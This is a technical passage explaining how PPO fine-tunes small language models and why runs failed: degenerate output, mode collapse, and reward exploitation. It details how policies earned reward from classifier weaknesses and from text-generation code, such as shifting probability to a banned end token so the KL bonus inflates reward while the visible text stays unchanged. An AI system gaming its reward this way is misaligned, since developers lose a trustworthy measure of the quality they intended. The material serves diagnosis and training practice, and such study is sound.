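# Degenerate Outputs and Reward Exploitation in Small-Model PPO Runs

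## What was being trained, and how does PPO change a language model?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017 for tasks such as simulated robot control and video games. From 2019, researchers also used it to fine-tune language models. The model writes some text, a program or a person scores it, and PPO adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers and hobbyists tried this on open models, many of them small enough to train on one or a few graphics cards, and their runs often went wrong. Common failures included repeating a word, printing strings of unrelated tokens, answering every prompt with nearly the same sentence, and writing bad text that scored well. Researchers also measured a related effect called overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant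 to measure falls. OpenAI's 2020 summarization work showed this effect, and more systematic measurements followed from 2022. Some of the small-model failures may have been early cases of overoptimization, and others may have come from weak models or faulty code. Telling them apart requires knowing what people were training and how PPO works on text.

### The models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, released GPT-J (6 billion parameters) in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) in February 2022. In 2023 it released Pythia, a series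 of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

These models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so the natural task was to continue a piece of text in a desired style.

### One PPO step on a movie review

Most newcomers first encountered PPO by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a write-up from Weights & Biases, a company whose software logs training runs, describes a typical attempt. At each step, GPT-2 receives the opening words of 256 reviews from the film site IMDB and completes them. A BERT model trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones then scores the results. The run takes about two hours on a single graphics card.

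The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token. Given the prompt "This film was", it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the continuation is long enough. There are roughly 10^113 possible 24-token continuations, so nobody can check a scorer on more than a tiny fraction of them.

The classifier then reads the prompt and continuation together and returns one number. PPO needs only that number from the scorer, so a metric, a human rater or a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two texts people prefer) could replace the classifier.

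Next comes a penalty for drift. Before training starts, the program sets aside a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. For each continuation it works out how much likelier the text is under the policy than under the reference model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for nearly everything after it, define the reward as

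R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation and r is the score. The policy gives the continuation probability π, and the reference model gives it probability ρ. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of drift, measured by the log-ratio log(π/ρ). The average of this log-ratio over text sampled from the policy is the KL divergence, in units called nats. At 6 nats, a typical continuation is about 400 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

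Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) supplies numbers for a tiny case. (Hugging Face is the company behind the most widely used library of open language models, and RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The prompt is the word "usually" and the continuation is ", he would". Programs work with logarithms of probabilities because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The post imagines how one update might shift the policy and a score of 0.4 for the text. With β at 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's style tasks, the sums come out like this:

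| Token | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | +0.6351 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 |
| Whole text | −12.1883 | −11.9273 | +0.2610 | 0.361 |

The table subtracts the penalty, as the paper does, although the last line of the post adds it. The score is applied only to the last token, while the penalty is applied to each token separately. The word "would" has gone from a probability of 2.1% to 3.9%, so it incurs a penalty. The comma has become less likely, so it earns a small bonus. The log-ratio can therefore be negative for a single token or even a single text, but its expected value cannot be negative when texts are sampled from the policy's unmodified distribution.

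PPO compares the reward with a prediction from the value head, a small extra output layer that learns to estimate, from the text so far, how much reward is still to come. If the reward is 0.361 and the value head predicted 0.2, the continuation did better than expected, and PPO makes its tokens more likely. If the prediction was 0.5, PPO makes the same tokens less likely, even though the classifier gave them the same score. The difference between the reward and the prediction is called the advantage. In practice, the program calculates an advantage for every token by combining the value head's predictions at different points in the text.

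The last stage changes the model's weights, within limits. For each token, PPO takes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy sampled the text. It then maximizes the smaller of two quantities: the ratio times the advantage, and the same product with the ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the smaller quantity. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering its probability stops helping once it has become 20% less likely.

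The clip limits change only loosely. Ziegler and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch of text, and at the first step every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. A single large step can also overshoot the range, as with the rise in "would" above, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.89. The clip also limits only movement since the latest batch was sampled. A token whose probability rises by a fifth in each of ten batches ends up about six times as likely, and OpenAI's style runs went through about 2,000 batches. Of the two safeguards, only the KL penalty depends on the total distance from the original model.

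### What β does, and how the controller adjusts it

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several purposes. It discourages the policy from concentrating probability on a few outputs, and it keeps the text within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, since the human raters judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They wrote that without the penalty, a policy trained on the sentiment score would produce incoherent text.

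How strongly β matters is visible from the policy that would be optimal under the formula. Its probabilities are proportional to

ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

which means that it takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. OpenAI scaled its reward models so that scores on the original model's text had a standard deviation of 1. Take two continuations whose scores differ by one such unit. At β = 0.1, which the paper used for summarizing news articles, the optimal policy shifts the odds toward the better one by a factor of about 22,000. At β = 0.03, the value for summarizing Reddit posts, the factor is around 3 × 10^14. A slight, possibly mistaken preference in the scorer is then enough to settle everything.

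Real runs stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 124M model on a known sentiment reward, for which they could estimate the optimum. They found a significant gap after 2 million continuations, and longer training largely closed it. So a run may look healthy partly because it stopped early.

A fixed β has a practical drawback too. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after every batch:

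e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the error is 0.5. Clipping reduces the error to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153. It would rise by the same 2% if the KL were 60. When the KL is below target, β falls and the penalty on drift shrinks.

This controller is slow, taking at least 35 batches to double β. The code version scales the adjustment by batch size, so with batches of 256, as in the movie-review exercise, β changes by at most about half a percent per batch and takes at least about 136 batches to double. In that time, a policy that finds a strange, high-reward way of writing can move far from the original model.

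The KL in this formula is the policy's distance from the reference model. PPO programs also log the distance between successive versions of the policy, and the two are easy to mix up. Hugging Face mixes them up in its description of the controller, where it refers to the "previous policy" instead of the reference model.

### Where the tools came from

OpenAI's 2019 experiments used the 774M-parameter version of GPT-2. Hired raters picked the best of four continuations, a reward model was trained on their choices, and PPO trained the policy against the reward model. For the style tasks, this worked with only 5,000 comparisons. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that raters preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

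OpenAI released code only for the 124M model, and that code was hard to run. When Hugging Face tried in 2023, it needed eight graphics cards with 32 GB of memory each, a configuration it could rent only from Amazon, at $31 an hour. Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences* records that the repository is now archived, with a warning that the code may no longer work.

Most hobbyists instead used TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), Leandro von Werra's reimplementation of the method in PyTorch on top of Hugging Face's model library. The repository dates from March 27, 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The early package description on PyPI, the Python package index, lists a short series of notebooks, including one that adds a value head to GPT-2, one that trains the BERT classifier on film reviews, and one that combines the two. Using a classifier instead of human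 raters made the exercise nearly free, but it also meant that nobody read the outputs unless the experimenter chose to.

Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the manual page for an early version of TRL, says the implementation "largely follows" OpenAI's 2019 paper. By default, β started at 0.2, the adaptive controller aimed for 6 nats, and the clip range was 0.2. A later edition, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, keeps these values. Many people therefore ran the same settings on models, prompts and scorers for which nobody had tuned them.

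CarperAI, a research group with roots in EleutherAI, extended the approach to bigger models with trlX. The library was initially inspired by von Werra's TRL, according to its introductory page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*. It has one set of trainers for models of up to 20 billion parameters, such as GPT-NeoX, and another for larger models. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) reported in *trlX* that the library can train models with more than 70 billion parameters, and that their results were comparable to those of the original studies they followed.

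The same introductory page shows how casually a user could define a reward. Its first example trains GPT-2 to maximize the number of times the string "cats" occurs in the output, so the ideal text is the word "cats" over and over. Another example rewards length alone. Both are there to demonstrate the syntax, and nobody would deploy the resulting models.

TRL closed part of the size gap in March 2023, when its developers published a guide to training a 20-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Hugging Face's *TRL* lists the guide among its posts.

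The two libraries have since fared very differently. TRL is actively used and developed. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the library's first stable version on March 31, 2026, reports more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month, and Hugging Face's *TRL* package page lists releases up to 1.12.0. The PPO trainer, however, is no longer in the stable part of the library, which covers supervised fine-tuning (training on example outputs), reward modeling and newer alternatives to PPO. It is now in an experimental section that may change without notice.

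TRL's current PPO trainer is also a different program from the one hobbyists ran, so anyone who installs it today to reproduce a failure from 2021 is testing different code. According to the current edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the implementation is based on *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt OpenAI's later summarization work with Pythia models. It uses a fixed β, 0.05 by default, and has no setting for an adaptive controller.

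Development of trlX has stopped, but the code remains available. Ecosyste.ms counted 99 open issues and dated the last change to more than two years before its count.

### Four kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is degenerate output, which a reader can recognize from a single sample. The text is no longer usable language. It might be one word repeated forty times or a string of unrelated tokens.

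In mode collapse, the policy comes to give a few near-identical outputs whatever the prompt. Each output may be a good sentence and may score well, so the collapse only shows up when comparing samples.

Reward exploitation means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. In these runs, the policy exploited either the scorer or the code around it. OpenAI's summarization models exploited the scorer by learning to copy whole sentences from the source, and OpenAI suspected that hurried raters were choosing whichever summary copied. As an example of exploiting the code, Weights & Biases mentions that PPO had exploited shortcuts in the text-generation routines of Hugging Face's library, and that the problem showed up in plots of log-probabilities. In such cases the reward can be wrong even if the classifier is entirely accurate, because the reward also includes the KL term,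 which the program has to compute correctly.

An ordinary programming error can look like any of these. One of OpenAI's code changes reversed the sign of the reward overnight, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to mark lowest. OpenAI attributes the fluency to the bug also reversing the sign of the KL penalty. If the bug had simply reversed both terms of the formula, it would have rewarded the policy for drifting and should have produced gibberish, so the short account probably leaves out some detail of the code. Either way, the policy did what the program rewarded rather than finding a loophole.

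The categories overlap because they describe different things. Degeneration is a property of a text, collapse is a property of a set of texts, and exploitation explains how the reward went up. If a GPT-2 model trained on the "cats" reward answered every prompt with "cats cats cats", its output would be degenerate and its policy would have collapsed, but it would count as a complete success under the reward.

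## What did policies write when too little tied them to the original model?

The appendix to OpenAI's 2019 paper shows samples from training without the KL penalty. They are as incoherent as Ziegler and colleagues had predicted, and they became the standard illustration of why the penalty exists. They are unusually easy to interpret because they come from the experiment with a known sentiment reward.

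### The mock-sentiment experiment

The policy was the 124M version of GPT-2. Instead of human raters, the researchers used a small classifier they had trained to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text is positive. A reward of 0 means a 50% probability, 2 means 88%, and there is no upper limit. The prompts were excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and the policy added 24 tokens to each.

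The researchers estimated the best score obtainable at each distance from the reference model by sampling many continuations from the reference model, weighting each by e^(r/β), and averaging the scores. As the policy's KL from the reference model increases, the reward rises and the samples become less natural.

The estimate of the optimum fails when the policy is far from the reference model. At a distance of 8 nats, the target in one set of runs, a typical text from the optimal policy is about 3,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference model, so a large sample from the reference model will contain many similar texts. At 30 nats the factor is about 10^13, and no practical sample is large enough. PPO policies kept earning more reward at such distances, where the researchers no longer had an optimum to compare them with, so the reward curve alone doesn't show where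 the text stops being readable.

With the penalty on, training on this classifier produced readable English that sounded like a customer review. One continuation, in a scene where a woman calmly stands up, reads, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." Another ends by advising someone to read the story again.

Without the penalty, the policy wrote this:

"! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

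The appendix prints two continuations for each of three prompts: a passage about a woman's love, an argument about clothes, and a conversation about an exploded aircraft. All six continuations are this same string. The policy's mean score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment under the classifier.

The researchers also tried a weaker safeguard, an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different texts. It is one of two parts of the KL divergence:

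KL(π, ρ) = −entropy(π) − average of log ρ(y|x) over the policy's texts

A KL penalty rewards the policy for variety and penalizes it for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model. An entropy bonus only rewards variety. OpenAI's bonus had a target entropy of 30 nats, which is as much variety as choosing evenly among about 10^13 texts.

The result was more varied gibberish. One sample reads "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly", and another has "Chloe" in place of "Liam". ("prisingly" is a token, the end of "surprisingly".) All six samples differ, but every one contains "Love this ride instantly", and the mean score was again about +8.0. Variety alone didn't keep the text readable, whereas the reference model's probabilities did.

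### Why gibberish scores well

A classifier gives a score to any string of tokens and has no separate output for text that isn't a review. Training on Amazon reviews constrains its scores only for texts that resemble Amazon reviews. Other texts get whatever score the fitted weights happen to produce, and among some 10^113 possible continuations, a few will score very high by accident. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the TRL manual, compares such texts to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a classifier go wrong.

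The accident isn't completely random, since satisfied customers do write "easily", "instantly" and "love this". The classifier may have learned to add up such words and mostly ignore their order, which would work well on real reviews because people write those in sentences. OpenAI didn't examine the classifier's internals to check, and this guess doesn't explain "These These These".

Scores on nonsense can also be erratic. In 2025 a programmer rebuilt the method from scratch and trained GPT-2 against a film-review classifier that scored texts from 0 to 1. One failed run produced strings made almost entirely of "BAD", "loved", "Kyle" and a few other fragments. Two samples that a reader could hardly tell apart scored 0.01 and 0.89.

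Using log odds as the reward makes the problem worse. A fluent text that the classifier rates 99% positive gets a reward of 4.6, and the gibberish at 99.97% gets 8.0. The probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but the 3.4 gap in reward still gives PPO a strong push toward the gibberish.

PPO learns only from texts that the policy has sampled, so it can't jump straight to such a string and probably gets there gradually. In an early batch, some continuations happen to contain "instantly" or an exclamation mark and score better than expected. The next batch contains more of these tokens, and texts with two such words score higher than texts with one. Words like "the" and "of" disappear over time because they add little to the score while using up some of the 24 places. A penalty stops this process when the next step would add more to the penalty than to the score. Without a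 penalty, the process can continue until the policy can't reach a higher score.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) argues that maximizing reward alone unavoidably turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. The expected reward is an average of the scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest score. This fits the six identical samples. With a perfect scorer, the policy would still produce only one text, but it would be a good one.

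### How strong does the penalty have to be?

The formula for the optimal policy, proportional to ρ · e^(r/β), takes only a few lines to derive. The steps here follow the proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). For a single prompt, penalized training tries to maximize

J(π) = average of r(y) − β · KL(π, ρ)

where the average is over texts y that the policy samples. Now define a second distribution by reweighting the reference model:

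π\*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all possible texts, and it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · [log π\*(y) − log ρ(y) + log Z]

Substituting this into the first line cancels the terms in log ρ and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π equals π\*.

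Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior belief about what text should look like, the score is evidence that revises it, and β expresses how much to trust the scorer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and no penalty as an infinite one, as if the score were certain.

In an invented example, a fluent continuation has a log-probability of −40 under the reference model and a reward of 2, while a junk string has a log-probability of −120 and a reward of 8. Leaving out the Z term, which is the same for both, their log-probabilities under the optimal policy are −40 + 2/β and −120 + 8/β. The junk string is therefore more likely when β is below 0.075.

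| β | Fluent text | Junk string | Likelier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −26.7 | −66.7 | Fluent, by a factor of 2 × 10^17 |
| 0.10 | −20.0 | −40.0 | Fluent, by 5 × 10^8 |
| 0.08 | −15.0 | −20.0 | Fluent, by about 150 |
| 0.075 | −13.3 | −13.3 | Equal |
| 0.07 | −11.4 | −5.7 | Junk, by about 300 |
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 40.0 | Junk, by 2 × 10^17 |

The junk string is 80 nats less likely than the fluent text under the original model but earns 6 more in reward, so the two are equally likely at β = 6/80 = 0.075. Lowering β slightly, from 0.08 to 0.07, changes the odds from 150 to 1 in favor of the fluent text to 300 to 1 against it.

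The threshold depends on how many texts of each kind there are. If 10^12 junk strings were as good as this one, together they would overtake the single fluent text at a β of about 0.115. Many equally good fluent texts would lower the threshold again.

How tightly a given β ties a policy to the original model also depends on the scale of the reward, so we can infer very little from a β reported without that scale. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, which is why the derivation in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) can set β to 1 and absorb it into the reward. Suppose the rewards of 2 for the fluent text and 8 for the junk are log odds, and someone uses the classifier's probabilities instead. The rewards become 0.881 and 0.9997, and the gap shrinks from 6 to about 0.12. The junk string then wins only if β is below about 0.0015, a threshold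 fifty times smaller than with log odds.

Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because Z grows by the same factor and cancels it.

Training may never reach this optimum, though. A string with a log-probability of −120 will never turn up in a batch of 1,024 samples from the reference model. The policy has to reach it through intermediate texts that each score higher than the last, and if there is no such path, a run can stay fluent even at a β below the formula's threshold. A run with faulty code or unstable updates, on the other hand, can end up producing junk even when the penalty outweighs the reward gained.

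Another defense is to update the reward model while the policy trains. In OpenAI's summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept sending fresh samples from the policy to human raters and retrained the reward model 19 times, so it learned from the kind of text the policy was currently writing. They found this important for summarization but unnecessary for the simpler style tasks. Most hobbyists used a fixed classifier, which can't improve in this way.

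### A controlled test on film reviews

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, varied the strength of the KL penalty on the task most newcomers tried. They gave the smallest GPT-2 up to 64 tokens of an IMDB review and had it write 48 more. A DistilBERT classifier, trained on reviews from the same dataset, scored how positive the text was. The penalty's coefficient, β, started at 0.1, and a controller adjusted it toward one of three KL targets. A fourth setting removed the penalty. They ran each setting with five random seeds and averaged the results. They measured fluency by perplexity, where lower is better.

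| Setting | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Target KL 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 |
| Target KL 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 |
| Target KL 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

(The targets look tiny next to TRL's 6 nats because the paper defines the KL per token. Over 48 tokens, 0.1 comes to about 5 nats.)

Removing the penalty roughly tripled the gain in sentiment and made the text clearly less fluent. Results also varied more across seeds, with a standard deviation in sentiment score of 0.061, against 0.012 at the loosest target. Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested their own variant of PPO, which blocks the policy from choosing tokens that a recent copy of the policy considers unlikely. This restriction did not replace the penalty. Without the penalty, the variant's sentiment score rose from 0.611 to 0.858, with a similar loss of fluency.

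The unpenalized policies wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of what the review was about. Too weak a penalty can evidently produce either word salad or good English that ignores the prompt.

Several differences from OpenAI's experiment could explain the milder result:

- The policies had less opportunity to drift. Training consisted of 50 rounds of updates, against roughly 2,000 batches at OpenAI, and the learning rate was 14 times lower. Stock praise may simply be an earlier stop on the way to "easily easily easily".
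- Ramamurthy and colleagues sampled each token from the 50 likeliest candidates only. That keeps most strange tokens out of the text at the start of training, although it can also distort the measured KL and even make it negative.
- Their classifier had learned from film reviews and was scoring film reviews. OpenAI's had learned from product reviews and was scoring fragments of novels.
- Their sentiment scores ran from 0 to 1, so the policy had little to gain once a text was clearly positive.

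Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. Going by arithmetic alone, the first seems the most likely, because a policy trained for one-fortieth as many rounds at a fraction of the learning rate has much less opportunity to change.

### Reports from individual runs

The remaining reports come from people who were trying to get something else to work. None of them isolated the effect of β, and for several the cause is unknown. If the bad text scored well, the policy may have exploited a weakness in the scorer; otherwise, the training itself probably failed.

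In *TRL loss blowing up*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, RajSang described using TRL to improve Pegasus, a summarization model, on a set of CNN articles. The reward was based on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. The loss exploded and the model produced gibberish. Gibberish shares few words with a real summary and should score badly on ROUGE, so the check points to a breakdown, and reward exploitation is unlikely. RajSang didn't give β, and people who replied asked for code but didn't diagnose the problem.

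A case from January 2022 is harder to judge. A TRL user was training GPT-2 against a topic classifier, which might give 0.973 to a text that read like a politics article and 0.001 to one that didn't. After several rounds of PPO, the output became repetitive snippets or meaningless text, and adjusting β didn't help. The user suspected that this happened because the classifier never gave negative scores, or because they hadn't first fine-tuned GPT-2 on related text.

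Under the formula, adding a constant to every score leaves the optimum unchanged, which makes the first suspicion doubtful. The formula also suggests that these runs were far from their optimum. With scores between 0 and 1 and TRL's default starting β of 0.2, the optimal policy can shift the odds between two texts by a factor of at most e^5, or about 150. Meaningless text that starts out tens of nats less likely than meaningful text would still be much less likely after that shift. Either the adaptive controller had lowered β a lot, or something else went wrong, such as unstable updates or a fault in the sampling code. Repetitive snippets are less surprising, because GPT-2 already gives a high probability to a phrase it has just repeated. The user reported neither the values of β nor the rewards of the bad texts, so the cause is unknown.

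In the 2025 rebuild of GPT-2 training, two runs on the medium-sized model turned to nonsense after about 60 of 200 rounds. One produced "good one good to good" at length and scored 0.95. The other produced the "BAD" and "Kyle" strings and drifted toward negative words, although the reward was for positive ones. In both, the value head's error exploded. The programmer blamed the method of calculating advantages, combined with copying the final reward to every token. That plausibly explains the instability, but the score of 0.95 shows that the classifier was also rewarding nonsense.

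After changing the calculation, the same programmer trained the smallest GPT-2 to write negative reviews. Lowering β from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 made the reward rise faster. The reviews stayed mostly grammatical but relied heavily on "bad", "awful", "terrible" and "horrible". The penalty was weaker than a comparison with OpenAI's β values would suggest, because the program multiplied β by the average KL per token. For a text of 50 tokens, a β of 0.5 applied to that average is equivalent to roughly 0.01 per nat of total KL. The runs also allow only a rough comparison of β values, since other settings changed between them and each configuration ran only once.

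Tong (2025), in *Manifold Percolation*, reports a collapse in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama during PPO training on IMDB with a sentiment reward. At step 300, the sample is a coherent complaint about a film's songs that breaks off mid-sentence and repeats "ARCHAR" to the end. Tong calls this reward hacking because plain PPO earned more reward than a version with an added term that kept the spread of its texts close to the original model's. That comparison tests the added term, not the KL penalty, whose β the paper doesn't give. The paper also prints only one sample per model, without its score, so it doesn't show that this text earned the higher reward. If the reward was for positive sentiment, a complaint followed by a meaningless syllable seems unlikely to have earned it.

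Some practitioners treated a high KL as a warning sign in itself. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, used TRL to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, rewarding it for matching styles such as "negative and informal", as judged by classifiers. They tried starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4 with the adaptive controller, and discarded every run that finished above 20 nats. In their experience, such runs tended to exploit the reward through repetition, but they didn't report how many runs they dropped or how repetitive those were.

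Staying under 20 nats didn't guarantee fluent text either. For the negative and informal style, perplexity ranged from 31 to 99 depending on how de Langis and colleagues turned the classifiers' outputs into a reward. The highest perplexity came from using the raw outputs, which have no upper limit, like OpenAI's log odds. That model was also the least repetitive of the group, so low fluency doesn't always come with repetition.

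Hugging Face advises a stricter limit, keeping the KL between 0 and 10. Any such limit is a rule of thumb because the KL adds up over tokens, so 20 nats spread over 24 tokens changes the writing much more than 20 nats over 200. The experimenter can also enforce a limit without a penalty by stopping the run when the KL reaches it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at the same KL.

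## How did policies earn reward from the text-generation code?

A KL penalty, a KL target and a KL limit for stopping training all depend on the program measuring the KL correctly. In some early TRL runs, the measured KL was negative. The program subtracts β times the KL from the score, so a negative KL adds to the reward. A policy could earn this extra reward without writing better reviews or summaries.

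### Why exact sampling rules out a negative KL

For a single text, the log-ratio log(π/ρ) is negative whenever the text is less likely under the policy than under the reference model. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the reference model might give them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the policy gives them 60% and 40%. The log-ratio is then −0.41 for the first token and +1.39 for the second. The policy draws the first token 60% of the time, so the average log-ratio is 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.4 × 1.39, or about 0.31 nats.

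No choice of probabilities can make this average negative. The proof needs only the fact that log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z:

−KL(π, ρ) = average of log(ρ/π) ≤ average of (ρ/π − 1) = Σ ρ(y) − 1 ≤ 0

The averages are over texts drawn from π. Weighting ρ/π by π leaves ρ, the reference model's probabilities, which can't add up to more than 1. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, points out that a finite batch can still give a negative estimate by chance. Such errors even out over many batches, so if the KL stays negative, the program probably isn't drawing its texts from π.

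Text-generation functions often depart from π on purpose. Most people use them to get readable text, so the functions can ban certain tokens, drop unlikely ones or pad short outputs. PPO programs then compute the probabilities in a separate pass. For example, in Lambert's sample code for the KL penalty, from *Regularization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, one call generates the tokens and another computes their probabilities under each model. The second call doesn't account for any changes the first made to the probabilities.

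Let s be the distribution that the code really draws from. The program then measures

average over s of log(π/ρ) = KL(s, ρ) − KL(s, π)

The difference between the two terms on the right can be negative, even though neither term can be. The difference falls when the policy gives less probability to texts that the sampler produces anyway.

### The banned end token

A language model ends a text by producing an end-of-text token. A minimum-length setting bans this token until the text is long enough. The code sets the token's probability to zero and scales up the other tokens' probabilities so that they add up to 1.

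Suppose the minimum is 20 tokens, and the reference model gives the end token a probability of 1% at every position. The policy puts 99.9% on the end token and divides the remaining 0.1% among the other tokens in the same proportions as the reference model. The sampler has to choose one of those other tokens, and the log-ratio is log(0.001/0.99), or about −6.9, whichever it chooses. At β = 0.2, this adds about 1.4 to the reward per token, or about 28 over the 20 tokens.

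Smaller shifts pay too. These figures treat the reference model's own probability for the end token as negligible:

| Policy's probability for the end token | Log-ratio per token | Added reward over 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.7 | 2.8 |
| 90% | −2.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | −4.6 | 18.4 |
| 99.9% | −6.9 | 27.6 |
| 99.9999% | −13.8 | 55.3 |

Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, the film-review exercise from an early TRL manual, uses a classifier that gives "this movie was really good!!" a score of 2.6. Training raised the average score from 0.16 to 1.69. With a 20-token minimum, a policy could get a larger increase by moving half its probability to a banned token that never appears in the output. A policy with 90% of its probability on that token would earn more than even the gibberish in OpenAI's experiment, which had a mean score of 8.0.

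The text doesn't have to change. In this example, the sampler scales the other tokens' probabilities back up to the reference model's proportions, so a reader would see ordinary GPT-2 output while the reward rose. The exploit would become visible once the ban ended, because nearly every text would then stop at the minimum length. In a real run, the text might also deteriorate, because a bonus that varies between positions can obscure differences in the score.

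With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of −138, the adaptive controller lowers β, as it would for a policy too close to the reference model. This shrinks the bonus but also weakens the penalty on real drift. The change is also slow. At the film-review exercise's settings, β would fall from 0.2 to about 0.13 over the whole run of 79 batches.

In the minimum-length case, a policy earns reward by making the end token very likely and all other tokens very unlikely. One edition of Hugging Face's training FAQ describes this backwards, with a very low probability for the end token and very high ones for the others. If the policy cut the end token from 1% to almost nothing, the other tokens would rise from 99% to 100% in total, and the log-ratio of each would be +0.01. Over 20 tokens, that would lower the policy's reward by about 0.04. Another edition, quoted in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence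 RLHF implementation*, describes the case correctly. The person who started the thread couldn't see why such settings would make the KL negative, and the FAQ doesn't work through an example.

### Padding, top-k sampling and greedy decoding

Programs usually generate texts in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones until they match the longest. The policy doesn't generate these tokens, so their probabilities under it can become extremely low without affecting the text. If a padding token has a probability of one in a million under the policy and one in a thousand under the reference model, it contributes −6.9 to the KL if the program counts it. Stopping early then also increases the reward, because shorter texts get more padding.

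The remedy is to leave padding out of the sum. GPT-2 has no padding token, so TRL's examples pad with the end token. The program therefore has to count the end token that finishes the text and ignore the copies after it.

Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Suppose k is 50, and the reference model gives its top 50 tokens 80% of the probability. The policy moves half of that to the other 50,207 tokens but keeps the top 50 in the same order and proportions. The sampler never draws from those other tokens, so the text stays the same. Each sampled token now has a log-ratio of log(0.4/0.8), or −0.69, which adds 0.14 to the reward at β = 0.2. Unlike moving probability to the banned end token, this trick has a limit, because the top 50 can only remain the most likely tokens if they hold at least 50/50,257 of the probability, about 0.1%.

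Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. In the two-token example, it would take the first token every time, and the program would measure an average of −0.41 instead of +0.31.

Developers can still influence length or randomness safely. Ziegler and colleagues wanted less random text than GPT-2 normally produces, so they sampled at a temperature below 1, which favors likely tokens. They built the temperature into the starting model by rescaling its outputs, so the policy and the reference model both included the change and the program could sample from the policy exactly. They also wanted each continuation to have a sentence ending between tokens 16 and 24. During PPO training, they gave any continuation without one a fixed reward of −1 rather than forcing a period into the text. The example command in Hugging Face's current PPO manual includes a similar penalty for texts that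 never reach the end token.

### What von Werra found in 2020

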